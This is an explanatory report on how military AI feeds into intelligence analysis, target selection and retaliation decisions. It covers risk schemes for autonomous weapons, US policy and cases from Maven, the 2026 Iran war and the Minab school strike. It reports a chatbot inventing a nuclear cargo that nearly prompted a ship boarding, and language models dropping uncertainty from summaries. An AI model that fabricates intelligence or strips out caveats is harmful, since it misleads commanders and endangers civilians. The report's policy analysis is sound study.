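# Military AI in the Chain of Decision: Intelligence Analysis, Target Selection and the Authorisation of Retaliation

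## Which military decisions does AI feed into, and who makes them?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once took a trained person's judgement, such as picking vehicles out of satellite images, translating intercepted calls, proposing targets, steering weapons and warning of incoming missiles. Most of it produces a label, a score, a map or a paragraph of text for someone in a chain of command to act on, and does not fire weapons itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of advisory software to the 1970s, when its designers relied on intricate decision trees. Since then, developers have largely moved from writing rules by hand to training systems on data.

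A decision support system is software that analyses information or recommends an action for a person who makes the decision. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress. The Pentagon has its own definition, in a directive it last revised in January 2023. Its central test is close to the definition above, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), and it includes weapons that an operator can override. The wording may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*,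 a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

People in this field also describe the human as in, on or out of the "loop". A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop can stop a system that otherwise acts by itself. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. A decision support system keeps a human in the loop by design, while an autonomous weapon runs with a human on the loop or out of it. These terms describe only the human's position, so an officer who approves a proposal every minute and one who spends a week on a single case are both in the loop, though it is disputed whether both are deciding.

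### One target, from first sighting to damage report

The targeting cycle is the set of steps from finding a possible target to approving, attacking and assessing it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into six phases, and American officers learn nearly the same six from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JTS Student Guide*. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes phases that, in practice, overlap and feed back into each other. It draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners.

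An invented target might be an old grain warehouse at the edge of a river town, where an enemy army has begun to store rocket motors. A bakery stands forty metres away.

Before anyone has noticed the warehouse, the North Atlantic Council, where NATO's member states sit, approves broad categories of target, such as military supplies and storage sites. It also sets the level of civilian harm it will permit in the operation. The commander of the joint task force, who runs the campaign, turns these decisions into objectives and guidance for the staff. If ammunition storage is not in an approved category, targeting the warehouse requires a new decision from the Council, however good the intelligence is.

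The next step is collection, in which drones and satellites film the town. Intelligence staff decide where to point the sensors, following the commander's priorities. Software can search the footage for vehicles, count them and flag changes from one day to the next. Figures that Ekelhof gathered in 2018, before most current tools existed, show why this is appealing. A single drone's video feed occupied at least three technicians, and analysts spent 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the counts into spreadsheets. They got through only 10 to 15 percent of the material. But if the software misses the night when the trucks came, no analyst looks at the warehouse and no later safeguard comes into play.

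If the program does flag the trucks, analysts must then identify the building, and NATO asks them for its location, function, significance and description. The location is easy to establish, but the program has only recognised military trucks, so analysts must infer the building's function from the trucks, phone intercepts, purchase records and perhaps an informant. They must also work out how the warehouse fits into the enemy's rocket supply as a whole, because hitting it is pointless if three others can replace it. This can take months. Ekelhof found no military software that did it in 2018 and expected demand for some. Commercial products have since moved in that direction. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data and, by the company's account, alerts users when conditions they have set are met and answers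 questions in plain English. Before the warehouse is considered further as a target, intelligence staff at least one level of command above the task force coordinate a check on the accuracy of the file.

The warehouse then joins a list of candidates. In the broad sense, a target nomination is a proposal by a person or a machine to attack a particular person or object, and software can make one by scoring and ranking everything in a database. NATO uses the term only for a later, more formal step. First, a validation board chaired by the task force commander or a delegate checks whether the candidate fits the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement and the law, and whether the sources are credible. The air, land, sea and special-operations commands nominate it for attack only after that. A machine's nomination therefore comes near the beginning of the process, and several groups of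 people still have to agree to it.

Legal review applies throughout and is strictest here. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, imposes three duties relevant to this report. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that avoid or reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm excessive.

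For the warehouse, distinction depends on whether the motors are inside. When there is doubt about a normally civilian object, NATO's rule is to presume that it makes no contribution to military action. The United States entered a formal reservation to that rule, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption. The disagreement matters to software developers because an output of "probably a depot" could stop an attack under NATO's rule but leave the question open under the US position.

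The rules on proportionality and precautions require the attacker to consider the bakery. Trained analysts estimate the likely civilian casualties and damage for a given weapon, angle and hour. They have used software for this for years; Ekelhof mentions one program for estimating collateral damage and another for predicting a weapon's effect on its target. The calculation may show that using a smaller bomb at three in the afternoon would spare the bakers, who start work at two in the morning. It cannot determine whether the remaining harm is excessive, because that depends on how much the rocket motors matter to the campaign. NATO describes the method as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it, and requires that judgement even when the estimate falls within the level the Council has approved. Legal advisers review the target and give advice, but the commander remains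 responsible.

The commander approves, rejects or suspends each target at a separate board, attended by legal and political advisers and representatives of the member states. Targets are suspended when there isn't enough intelligence. Software can sort the nominations, match weapons to targets and check whether two units are about to fly through the same airspace. Approved targets go on a prioritised list, which in NATO's system is a formal order to attack them. A member state whose aircraft would carry out an attack can still refuse if its own government's rules don't allow it to strike that target.

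The air command now plans the mission, going through much the same questions in more detail, and a crew carries it out. Software helps to find the building again, track movement around it and guide the bomb. The crew has its own duty to suspend the attack if a school bus pulls up at the door, even if the building is still on the list. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may come earlier, when somebody activates it. What it then attacks depends on its target profile, the set of sensor readings it treats as a target.

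Assessment is the last stage of the targeting cycle. Analysts compare images from before and after a strike, using software to mark the differences, and advise the commander whether to strike again. They also have to track civilian casualties, which is harder. Ekelhof points out that harm on the ground may not be visible from the air and that finding it can take an on-site investigation. These assessments can overstate how well a targeting program works, because its worst mistakes are the most likely to be missing from them.

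Soldiers call this process deliberate targeting, and it suits targets that are unlikely to move, such as buildings. If a truck leaves the warehouse with a loaded launcher, the staff turn to dynamic targeting, which normally deals with the current day's operations. They must still identify the target, estimate the harm and get approval, but they may have only minutes, so they agree in advance who may authorise what. Close combat and self-defence fall outside the targeting cycle.

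### From the operator to the head of government

Who has authority depends on the question being decided. The operator, who may be an analyst at a screen, a pilot or the crew of an air-defence battery, judges whether an object is what it seems to be and whether to continue an attack already under way. The operational commander decides which objects to attack, in what order, and how much harm to civilians to accept. Political leaders decide whether to fight at all, which categories of target may be attacked and, after an attack on their own country, whether and how to retaliate.

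NATO delegates control to the lowest level it reasonably can and refers cases to a higher level when they exceed the authority it has delegated. If an analyst finds that the warehouse also holds chemical agents, for example, the task force may lack the tools to estimate what a strike would release over the town, and the expected harm may exceed what its commander can authorise. The case then goes to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, NATO's top operational officer, who can approve the attack, reject it or refer it to the Council.

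Information passes along the same chain and loses detail on the way. For example, a program labels a shape in a video as a military truck, with a confidence score of 0.87. An analyst who has seen forty such labels writes that the building is probably a depot. The validation board reads that sentence along with a few pages of supporting material, and the commander sees a line on a list. After the strike, staff count the building as one of a dozen depots destroyed and report that the enemy's rocket supply is failing. Ministers read that report while considering whether to widen the war or offer terms. Each reader treats the previous one's judgement as fact, unless someone has passed on the uncertainty too.

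Decisions about retaliation have the same structure, with fewer boards in between. NATO has said that a severe cyber-attack could lead it to invoke Article 5, its collective defence clause. Before ministers could do that, specialists would have to establish who was behind the attack, and much of their evidence would be software output. Warning of a missile attack likewise begins with sensor data that a program has sorted into threats and noise. Nuclear weapons lie outside NATO's joint targeting doctrine and have their own command and control system, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which leaders order or withhold their use.

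### How different software goes wrong

A mistake is more dangerous at some of these points than at others, but the kind of mistake depends on the kind of software. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another, and they recommend dropping the term "AI" from the debate wherever possible. Their advice is hard to follow in full, but they are right to distinguish between types, as the warehouse example shows.

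Rule-based software applies instructions that a person wrote, such as raising an alert whenever more than five heavy trucks stop at the same building after midnight. A rule can fail in situations its author did not anticipate, for example when a late harvest sends farmers to the grain store at night. The fault is at least easy to find, because the rule gives the same answer every time and anyone who reads it can see what went wrong.

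An image classifier is a program that has learned from labelled pictures to assign labels to new ones. It has no written definition of a military truck that someone could check to find out why it mistook a combine harvester for one. It tends to fail on scenes unlike its training pictures (snow, camouflage netting, a new model of vehicle), and a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that a scene resembles them. The size of the training set is a limited guide to how well the program will work. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile whose software learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images, and Wood and colleagues object that this amounts to under ten hours of film. The comparison is a little unfair, because neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical, while well-chosen stills differ more. A buyer would want to know which seasons, angles and vehicles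 the frames covered. Programs that analyse speech have a similar weakness with dialect, and can flag a harmless local expression as suspicious.

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and can act through software. Vendors offer language models to military staffs for drafting reports, summarising intelligence and querying databases. The models can invent details, leave out qualifications or give a different answer when the user rewords a question. Their errors read as well as their correct statements, so the reader has to check the source to find them. For example, a summary might turn an analyst's note of "possibly rocket motors, one informant, unconfirmed" into "rocket motor storage site", and nothing in the summary would show that the claim was uncertain.

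Products now on sale combine these kinds of software, so one error can cause another. For example, the classifier might mistake two harvesters for military trucks, which pushes the count past five and causes the rule to raise an alert. A language model then turns the alert into a sentence in the commander's morning briefing, without the score of 0.87.

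## How can military uses of AI be ranked by risk?

An armed force has a limited number of testers, lawyers and engineers, so it has to decide which software they should examine most closely. A classifier that counts trucks at a grain warehouse, a language model that drafts the morning briefing and a guidance system in a bomb can all fail, but the consequences would be very different. Applying the same safeguards to all of them would slow down harmless systems and leave too little effort for the dangerous ones.

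Any ranking has to group systems before anyone knows exactly how soldiers will use them. Wood and colleagues catalogue military AI, from office software to weapons that complete an attack on their own, but do not rank the entries. They caution that the context and limits of a deployment usually matter more than the system itself to whether its use is permissible. The same face-recognition program could check badges at a gate or identify a person to kill.

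### Two hierarchies with five levels

Ravi Panwar, a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army's signals corps, has developed the most detailed scheme. *A Qualitative Risk Evaluation Model for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (Panwar, 2024) ranks systems by the consequences of a malfunction, regardless of the technology they use. He is concerned with breaches of the law of war and with weapons that perform unreliably in battle.

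He puts every weapon above every decision support system, on the premise that software is less risky if it does not directly release a weapon. He then sorts the weapons by five properties:

- how the sensor, the decision and the weapon are connected (on one platform such as a tank, across a network, or within a swarm)
- autonomy (semi-autonomous, fully autonomous, or fully autonomous and still learning while in use)
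- type of target (non-lethal, lethal, or specifically seeking out people)
- type of operation (purely defensive or not)
- destructive power (nuclear or not)

These values allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. Panwar reduces them to ten classes of weapon, because some properties outweigh the others. For example, a fully autonomous weapon is normally high risk, but it moves up a level if it is nuclear and down one if it is purely defensive. He counts weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because a supervisor would struggle to intervene in a fast battle. He also adds two classes of decision support, for a total of twelve.

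Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought AI into intelligence analysis. His 2024 post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, presents a version of Panwar's model that the two men refined with specialists from several countries in unofficial talks.

| Level | Panwar | Shanahan |
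|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unacceptable: fully autonomous weapons that are nuclear, keep learning in use, or seek out people | Excessive: AI that replaces human judgement in authorising or executing a nuclear launch; possibly lethal autonomous weapons that keep learning in use |
| 2 | High: semi-autonomous nuclear weapons; armed swarms; other fully autonomous weapons on one platform; the decision-making part of a fully autonomous network | High: permitted weapons that need the strictest safeguards, such as a fully autonomous lethal weapon on one platform |
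| 3 | Medium: purely defensive autonomous weapons; semi-autonomous weapons; the sensors and launchers of an autonomous network | Medium: other permitted weapons, normally including every purely defensive autonomous system |
| 4 | Trust requirements: critical decision support, such as software that suggests attack options | Critical decision support: systems tied directly to fighting, such as a generative model that plans attacks |
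| 5 | Negligible: other decision support, such as logistics and maintenance | Non-critical decision support, such as personnel and finance |

Panwar and Shanahan disagree most about autonomous weapons that target people. Panwar would ban a fully autonomous drone designed to find and kill soldiers, while Shanahan would normally permit it but require strict testing. Panwar cites the duty of distinction and the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule applies. He still favours a ban on everything in his top risk level, though he admits that the moral argument looks weak because armies already design weapons to kill people, and that some strategists regard autonomous nuclear weapons as the ultimate deterrent.

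Shanahan also asks assessors to consider whether a weapon's effects are reversible, how urgent the need is, how ready the technology and its operators are, and what an army gives up by not using it. He offers no rule for combining the answers, so two careful reviewers could put the same weapon at different levels. Panwar places logistics software at the lowest level, negligible risk, but Shanahan reserves that level for systems outside both warfighting and warfighting support, which arguably excludes a program that forecasts ammunition needs.

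The levels are useful only if each has its own safeguards. Panwar suggests that nobody should develop the weapons at the top level. High-risk and medium-risk weapons would need testing and legal review at every stage, with more senior approval as the risk rises. Critical decision support may need software that can explain its output, and until that technology matures, commanders would need training against both too much and too little confidence in it. Codes of conduct would be enough for the rest.

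Panwar checked the scheme by sorting more than 25 existing weapons and seven notional or generic ones. This showed that most weapons fit one of its levels, but he did not compare the levels with any record of accidents, so it did not show that weapons at higher levels cause more harm. In his published examples, the American XQ-58 Valkyrie and an Israeli drone swarm used against Hamas have identical values on all five properties, yet he rates the Valkyrie high and the swarm medium. This seems to be because he treats the Israeli drones as the sensors and launchers of a larger network. If so, the rating depends on what an analyst counts as part of the system.

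Outsiders would have trouble applying the scheme. As Panwar points out, nobody can tell how autonomous a weapon is by looking at it, and its owner can often switch modes in software. He rates the Turkish Kargu-2 drone as high risk, for example, but would have rated it unacceptable if reports that it could recognise and hunt particular people had proved true. A software update could move a weapon into the forbidden class without changing its appearance, which is a problem for any treaty based on these levels.

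### The American lists of October 2024

In his 2024 post, Shanahan wrote that he could find no formal risk scheme for military AI in any country. That October, the United States adopted something close to one, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It sorted uses by the decision the software influenced and covered the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces.

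The framework prohibited nine uses. Most of them concerned civil rights, such as tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional freedoms, or letting AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status. Three bear directly on the chain of military decision:

- estimating civilian casualties and collateral damage before an attack, unless the system has gone through rigorous testing and trained staff oversee the estimate
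- issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a warning that lets readers recognise this
- removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons

The first two are really conditions of use. Only the nuclear item rules something out whatever the safeguards.

The framework's second category, below the prohibitions, was "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to security, rights or safety. A use was presumed high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced any of seven listed activities. These included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, running malicious code that could spread by itself, and using AI as the only means of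 producing finished intelligence. A third category covered decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring and dismissal.

An agency with a high-impact system had to write down the system's purpose, benefits and likely failures, and show that it suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. It also had to test the system in realistic conditions, obtain an independent evaluation where practicable, train operators, and guard against overreliance.

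Under this approach, an analyst's software could be high-impact even if it had no autonomy. A tool that labelled people as militants to help others decide whether to strike them would qualify, because the label affects those people's safety. A tool that proposed buildings as targets was not on the list, although it might have met the general definition. The framework left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

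These lists almost certainly no longer apply. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance." The framework was written to carry out Memorandum 25, a Biden-era order, so it is associated guidance on any natural reading, though the new memorandum does not name it.

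The new memorandum does not rank military uses. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, forbids their use for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and gives officials 90 days, until early September 2026, to issue a new governance policy and a classified annex. It places accountability with agency leaders and the chain of command, as Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09, which was still pending when Tan (2026) reviewed the directive's definitions in late July in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

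The change matters most for software that proposes targets. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to this software unless the Pentagon treats the software as part of a weapon. The high-impact category was the obvious place for it. The law of war and the ordinary targeting procedures still apply, but neither specifies how much testing the software needs before an analyst may use it.

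### Seven criteria and five uses

Together, the schemes suggest seven criteria, although none of them uses all seven. The most obvious is severity, which Panwar reduces to whether a weapon is nuclear, while the American framework covered risks to security and safety in general. Reversibility comes from Shanahan. Both five-level hierarchies rank uses by their closeness to force, with weapons above advice.

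Shanahan's idea of urgency includes the time available for review, which also explains why Panwar treats a supervised weapon as fully autonomous. The American rules on intelligence produced by AI alone are based on whether anyone can check the output independently, as a reader can by comparing it with a second source. Panwar's proposed remedy, software that explains itself, is a weaker check because an explanation from the same program may repeat its mistake.

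None of the schemes counts the decisions that a system affects, though Shanahan comes closest when he tells assessors to consider "cascading effects". The schemes also give little attention to a system's effect on an adversary's perceptions, because Panwar treats accidental escalation as a problem of operations short of war and leaves it out of his ranking. Any ranking that includes nuclear forces should include that effect. A government that doubts it could still retaliate after being struck first has a reason to attack early, and the Global Challenges Foundation (2025), which studies catastrophic risks, warns that military AI could erode states' confidence in their ability to retaliate and make false alarms more likely.

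The table scores five uses on the seven criteria, from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk). The scores are illustrative and are not based on measurements. They apply when a war is already under way and nobody catches the error.

| Criterion (illustrative scores) | Supply forecasting | Translation of intercepts | Target nomination | Drone that completes its attack after losing its link | Missile-attack assessment |
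|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of one error | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Difficulty of reversing the harm | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shortage of time for review | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Difficulty of an independent check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Number of decisions affected | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Closeness to force | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Effect on an adversary's perceptions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Likely level in Panwar's scheme (1 = most risk) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 or 3 | 4 |

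A supply forecast that is too low leaves an artillery battery short of shells, which could be deadly, but staff can check the forecast against a count of the stocks and send another convoy. The score for perceptions is low only because the war has begun. A week before a war, a rival that saw ammunition moving towards the border might think an attack was being prepared, so the score would rise to 4.

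Translation software might turn "the parts arrive tonight" into "the rockets arrive tonight". A linguist can check the translation against the recording, but only if someone doubts it, and the software may be handling thousands of calls a day. The danger depends heavily on where the mistranslation goes next, such as into an archive or to the top of a target file.

Target nomination gets middling scores for time and checking because both vary widely from case to case. Analysts may have months to study a warehouse but only minutes to study a truck that is driving away. To check a nomination, they also need evidence that did not come from the tool. If the same program found the trucks, matched the phone calls and wrote the summary, three apparently separate reasons to attack may come from a single error.

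In the case of the drone, an operator chooses a vehicle, jamming cuts the radio link, and the software finishes the attack. Nobody can see through the camera any more, so nobody has time to review the strike or any way to check it. If the operator had locked the drone onto the vehicle before the link was cut, Panwar would probably call the weapon semi-autonomous and rate it medium. If the drone has to find the vehicle again by itself, the rating rises to high. Its score for perceptions reflects the chance that it strikes after its owner has agreed to a ceasefire but can no longer call it back.

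Missile-attack assessment affects very few decisions, and different kinds of sensor can confirm or contradict a warning. It scores 5 for time because leaders may have only minutes to decide, and 5 for severity because a false alarm could lead to nuclear war. Yet it seems to belong at Panwar's fourth level, below the Bayraktar TB2, a remotely piloted drone that he rates medium. That ranking is hard to defend, and the American framework was better on this point because its nuclear prohibition covered the steps that inform a president's decision as well as those that carry it out.

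It is safer to look for dangerous combinations, such as severe harm with no time for review or moderate harm repeated across thousands of decisions, than to add up the columns. With equal weights, the totals are 11 for supply forecasting, 17 for translation, 25 for target nomination, 27 for the drone and 28 for missile-attack assessment. If the number of decisions counts double, nomination comes first with 30, ahead of missile-attack assessment with 29 and the drone with 28. The order at the top therefore depends on the choice of weights, which measurement cannot settle. Adding also lets a low score offset a high one, so a possible nuclear war counts for less because it would take only one decision.

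### Does risk rise with autonomy?

Panwar calls autonomy a dominant factor in a weapon's risk, and much of the public argument about military AI is based on the same view. One good reason for it is that a weapon that acts alone has no operator who might notice a school bus. Another is that many lawyers doubt a machine can make the value judgement that proportionality requires.

A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles has to act within seconds, so its crew can do little more than switch it on and stop it. But its task is narrow. It looks for small, fast objects heading for the ship, and few civilian things match that description. It could still hit a friendly aircraft, and the crew has to know when to turn it off. Panwar and Shanahan both rate purely defensive autonomous weapons as medium risk. Similarly, Panwar notes that Directive 3000.09 requires senior approval for most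 autonomous weapons, but not for supervised ones that defend bases or vehicles against urgent attacks and aim only at equipment.

However, "defensive" is a less reliable guide to risk than "narrow". Panwar's examples of purely defensive weapons include the SGR-A1, a South Korean robot sentry whose targets are people. If it fired without an operator's approval, it would be a medium risk under his rule for defensive weapons but unacceptable under his rule for weapons that seek out people.

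Now compare the gun with a tool that nominates targets and never fires at anything. Suppose that it proposes 5,000 targets during a campaign and that 4 percent of them are wrong. The number of wrong strikes is then

nominations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss.

Suppose a tool nominates 5,000 targets and 4 percent of them, or 200, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of the errors let 20 through, and reviewers who catch half let 100 through. An autonomous gun with the same error rate that fires 50 times without review makes two mistakes. Reviewers would have to catch 99 percent of the tool's errors to match that. These figures are invented and ignore how much harm each mistake does, but they show how a system with almost no autonomy can do more damage than one with a great deal.

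Defenders of the human check can use the same arithmetic. Without reviewers, all 200 wrong strikes would go ahead, so even the mediocre reviewers prevent 100 of them. People can also notice things the software wasn't designed to detect, such as washing lines on the roof of a supposed barracks. In NATO's procedure, several groups check a target before an attack, so an error leads to a wrong strike only if all of them miss it.

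A final check also leaves someone to answer for the decision. In a statement reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on the human operator and the chain of command. Shanahan agrees and sees no substantive difference in accountability with or without AI. Responsibility may well make an officer check more carefully, but it cannot provide more time or a second source. An officer who has neither may be answerable for a mistake that nobody in that position could have caught.

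The comparison with the gun also understates the risk of autonomous weapons in one respect. A single drone that completes its attack alone affects one decision, but an army may buy ten thousand with the same software. A fault in how they recognise vehicles could then affect as many decisions as a fault in a nomination tool, and no reviewer would be there to catch the errors. Mass production would raise the drone's score for the number of decisions from 1 to 5.

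Some autonomy reduces risk. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center describe warning systems that can pause an attack if they detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. Such a system acts without waiting for an order, but its false alarms delay an attack or lose a target, which is less serious than the deaths caused by a weapon's false alarms. The researchers also expect AI to reduce mistaken identification in some cases. A fair ranking would therefore compare each system with the method it replaces, which may be a tired analyst or an unguided shell. Panwar leaves that cost-benefit comparison to future work.

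Autonomy is a good guide to risk when the task stays the same, but a poor one for comparing different tasks. Removing the reviewers from a tool that nominates targets would make it more dangerous, but it does not follow that every tool with a reviewer is less risky than every weapon without one. Panwar's levels depend heavily on the reviewer. He rates software that picks targets and passes them straight to a launcher as high risk, at his second level. If an officer has to approve each target, he counts the same software as decision support and lowers it to the fourth level. That lower rating is justified if the officer catches nearly every error, but an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen does not reduce the risk.

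## What have AI systems for intelligence and targeting done in recent wars?

The value of an officer's approval depends on what information the officer receives and how fast it arrives. The fullest public accounts of these systems in use come from the American, Israeli and Ukrainian armed forces. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews the accounts available in September 2024. Nadibaidze and her colleagues warned that they could not independently verify these accounts and that outsiders have trouble telling what part a system played in a given attack.

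Officials, developers and former users have described the main systems as follows.

| System | Data in | What comes out | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (United States) | Drone and satellite images, radar, intelligence reports | Detected objects, recommended targets, suggested weapons | Commanders |
| Gospel (Israel) | Surveillance data of several kinds | Buildings to attack | Analysts, then commanders |
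| Lavender (Israel) | Data on the phones, contacts and movements of people in Gaza | A score for how likely each person is to be a militant (the military disputes this) | Intelligence officers |
| "Where's Daddy?" (Israel) | The locations of people already marked as targets | An alert when one of them goes home | Officers ordering the strike |
| Delta (Ukraine) | Drone video, satellite images, reports from units and civilians | A shared map of enemy positions | Unit commanders |
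| Kropyva (Ukraine) | Positions of targets and guns | Maps and firing calculations | Artillery commanders |
| GIS Arta (Ukraine) | Sightings from drones and observers | A suggestion of which unit should fire | Artillery commanders |

### The United States and Project Maven

Project Maven began in April 2017 because American drones were recording more footage than anyone could watch. By 2019 the footage from the Middle East totalled over four million hours. The Pentagon wanted image classifiers to find the vehicles and people in it, and thousands of workers labelled footage to train the classifiers. Google took part until 2018, when it let the contract lapse after its employees protested. The software company Palantir then took over Google's role.

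The name "Maven" now covers both the recognition programs and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software that shows images, radar and text together on one screen. Besides recognition errors, such as a mislabelled truck, the Maven Smart System can pass on a mistake that someone typed into a database years earlier.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that American forces were using the recognition programs in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017. It also describes the software's part in an attack during the 2019 US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of the surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground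 commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two of them died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi's account is right, the software worked as its designers intended, because there was a vehicle. The software could not identify who was inside, and a commander in the middle of a raid presumably had little time to find out.

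The best-known figures on speed come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the corps in 2024. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) summarises the result: 20 people using the software performed about as well as the Iraq war cell that handled urgent targets, which needed more than 2,000.

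That is a hundredfold reduction in staff. Kahn and colleagues also describe it as a hundredfold reduction in time, but headcounts alone cannot establish that. The comparison is between exercises and a war, and drones, satellites and networks improved a great deal in the two decades between them. It also seems to leave out the people elsewhere who label images, maintain databases and write the software. Even a tenfold reduction would transform a headquarters, though, and favourable counting probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

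The comparison measures output and is weak evidence of whether the targets were right. Probasco reported that the corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. Shared equally among 20 people, that is 50 decisions an hour each, or one every 72 seconds.

### The air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says Maven "supported" almost all of 13,500 American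 strikes, but does not specify whether that meant proposing targets, showing them on a map or something else.

Attacking a thousand targets in a day means attacking one every 86 seconds, but staff had longer than that to review each target because they had prepared lists before the war. A letter from the office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) to the defense secretary refers to "preselected lists of targets" for the opening strikes. It is unclear how much longer staff had. According to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), officials told Bloomberg that the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes and that the pace of the opening assault left less time for extra confirmation.

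The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Several steps separate a point of interest from an approved target, but points of interest still influence where analysts look.

In another language model error during the war, a chatbot used by a special operations analyst invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components bound for Iran aboard a Chinese-flagged ship, Torpey writes. The resulting intelligence report nearly led American forces to intercept and board the ship, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Officials found the mistake shortly before the operation, adds *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence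 Error* (Mehta, 2026).

Defenders of human checking can fairly count this as a success, but the check came late, after enough people had passed the claim along for the military to plan a boarding. The plan arose from a plausible paragraph that an analyst produced with a chatbot, and the case involved no targeting software.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). More is publicly known about AI's role in this strike than in almost any other, mainly because officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review talked to Bloomberg.

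As Torpey retells their account, the error was years old before any software ranked the site. American databases listed the compound as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 walls and separate entrances apparently divided the school from the base next door, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes, but in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record.

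In 2026 staff entered the school's site into Maven with other candidates, and it was listed as a recommended target for the first day. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the target before the launch. Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, had cut its team for that work from ten people to one.

American officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be responsible for the strike and that the cause was probably ordinary human error. Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that it was not responsible for the underlying data. This view has some historical support. In 1999, with no machine learning involved, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff relied on databases and maps that did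 not show its current location.

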